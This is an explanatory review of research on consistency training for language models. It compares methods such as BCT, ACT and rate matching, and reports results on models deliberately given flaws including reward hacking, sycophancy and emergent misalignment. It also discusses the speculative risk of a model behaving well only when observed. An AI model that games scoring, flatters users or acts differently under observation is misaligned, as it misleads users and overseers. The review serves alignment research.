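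On the trained cue, rate matching reduced cue-following less than BCT did. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching reduced cue-following on average across those cues, because BCT made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer inserted as its own. After rate matching, the models mostly kept mentioning the cue, but GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often.

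These measurements are somewhat noisy because the researchers compared only one clean answer with one wrapped answer per question, and the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark on which the models' accuracy was at most about 25%. Some answers must have switched by chance, and a model would not be expected to mention a cue that had no effect. If training removes most of the real cue-following, chance switches make up more of the remaining switches, so the rate of mentions falls even if the model mentions the cues that affect it as often as before. This can't explain the whole result, since BCT also reduced mentions of the other cues in GPT-OSS-20B, where it had not reduced cue-following on average.

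Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed about 2,000 to have a clear effect. But rate matching used 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 samples in total, so it took more computation than BCT. It can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several prompts towards their average. That could make answers depend less on the order of options, but Imran and colleagues tested rate matching only with clean prompts.

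### When the clean answers are already flawed

Copying clean responses helps only if those responses are good. As Irpan and colleagues acknowledge, training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four flaws:

- **Reward hacking:** exploiting weaknesses in how a task is scored, such as writing a program that only works on the known tests.
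- **Emergent misalignment:** showing harmful tendencies in many areas after training on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** treating any restaurant review that mentions the ambiance as positive.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Five of the methods fine-tune a model on its own responses. One picks the most probable of three responses, another uses a ranking model to choose among responses from different decoding methods, a third keeps answers that stay the same in another format, a fourth has the model revise a draft, and the fifth has the model score its own response. The other two are BCT and ACT.

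The table shows how often each flaw's rate fell and the average change in percentage points. The control trained the model on its own greedy answers, without choosing, checking or revising them.

| Flaw | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five methods | BCT | ACT | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
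| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | −0.7 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens flaws that vary between responses and strengthens those that are stable. The reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic ones nearly always produced the same kind of praise and agreement. Training on majority votes can similarly reinforce a wrong answer that the model already gives most often.

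The large reductions from BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a scoring system. After training with these two methods, the models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After the other five methods, they averaged about 52%, although a separate breakdown by model gives lower scores.

The rise in sycophancy may differ from Irpan and colleagues' results because the two studies started from different models. An ordinary model usually answers a clean prompt honestly, so training it to copy that answer reinforces honesty. Africa and Mani had already made their models sycophantic, and they say that the models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

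This explanation is less convincing for BCT and ACT than for the other methods. In the paper's example of a training pair, the clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. In the wrapped prompt, the user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. The two prompts are different requests and share almost no wording, whereas both prompts in each of Irpan and colleagues' pairs contained the same question. Poorly matched pairs could therefore explain part of the increase.

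The starting model also mattered. Averaged over the five self-generated methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Model size may matter too. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never fell and rose by an average of 23 points. These runs used only one random seed per setting, so Africa and Mani treat them as exploratory.

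### What the self-training control showed

Choosing among responses can make a flaw more or less common. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are sycophantic and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic responses always score higher, the chosen one is honest only when all three are, so it is sycophantic 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If honest responses always score higher, the chosen one is sycophantic 21.6% of the time (0.6³). If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 60%.

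Africa and Mani found that the scores were mostly unrelated to the flaws, so choosing among responses should have made little difference. The control, which trained on plain greedy answers, supports this for two of the flaws. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, at least as often as most of the consistency methods. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, whether or not the procedure enforces consistency.

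Sycophancy barely changed on average under the control but rose by an average of 4.2 points under the five methods. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or refining responses contributes to the increase. The evidence for this is weaker, because sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, which is within the range for the five methods (12–42%). When the researchers compared matching runs, only the method that checks answers across formats was significantly worse than the control (p = 0.042). Only two of the five methods choose among several responses, and one of those slightly reduced sycophancy on average, so selection is not the common factor. Revising a draft raised sycophancy most, by 7.8 points.

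### Is consistency a good training goal?

Pres and colleagues want developers to add a consistency term to ordinary training, and sycophancy is one of their main examples. An answer that agrees with the user can look reasonable until the same model gives a different answer to a user with a different opinion. They also argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is easier than writing the ideal response to every prompt, and that the model can usually already produce the desired behaviour in some contexts.

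They cite Africa and Mani's finding that such training can increase sycophancy. As an alternative to training for both goals at once, they suggest adding consistency training afterwards, with a limit on how far the model can change. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and retesting for safety problems afterwards, at the scale where the model will be used.

It is harder to decide which differences between prompts should matter. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some set of questions, and a particular user's suggestions are right 80% of the time. The model would score 80% by following the suggestions but only 60% by ignoring them. BCT can't teach a model when to follow suggestions if the ones it trains on are random, because following them never helps. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*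 (2026) describes this problem. Pres and colleagues' framework does allow for prompts that should produce different answers, such as a question asked before and after the model learns a relevant fact, but someone still has to specify which changes are relevant.

Pres and colleagues also consider a more speculative risk, that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, including how developers train and test it. A model with bad goals could use this representation to behave well only when observed. They respond that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit, and might even report an intention to deceive. That benefit depends on training the model's descriptions of its behaviour as well as its answers. In Imran and colleagues' experiments, training models to give matching responses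 made them less likely to mention what had influenced them.
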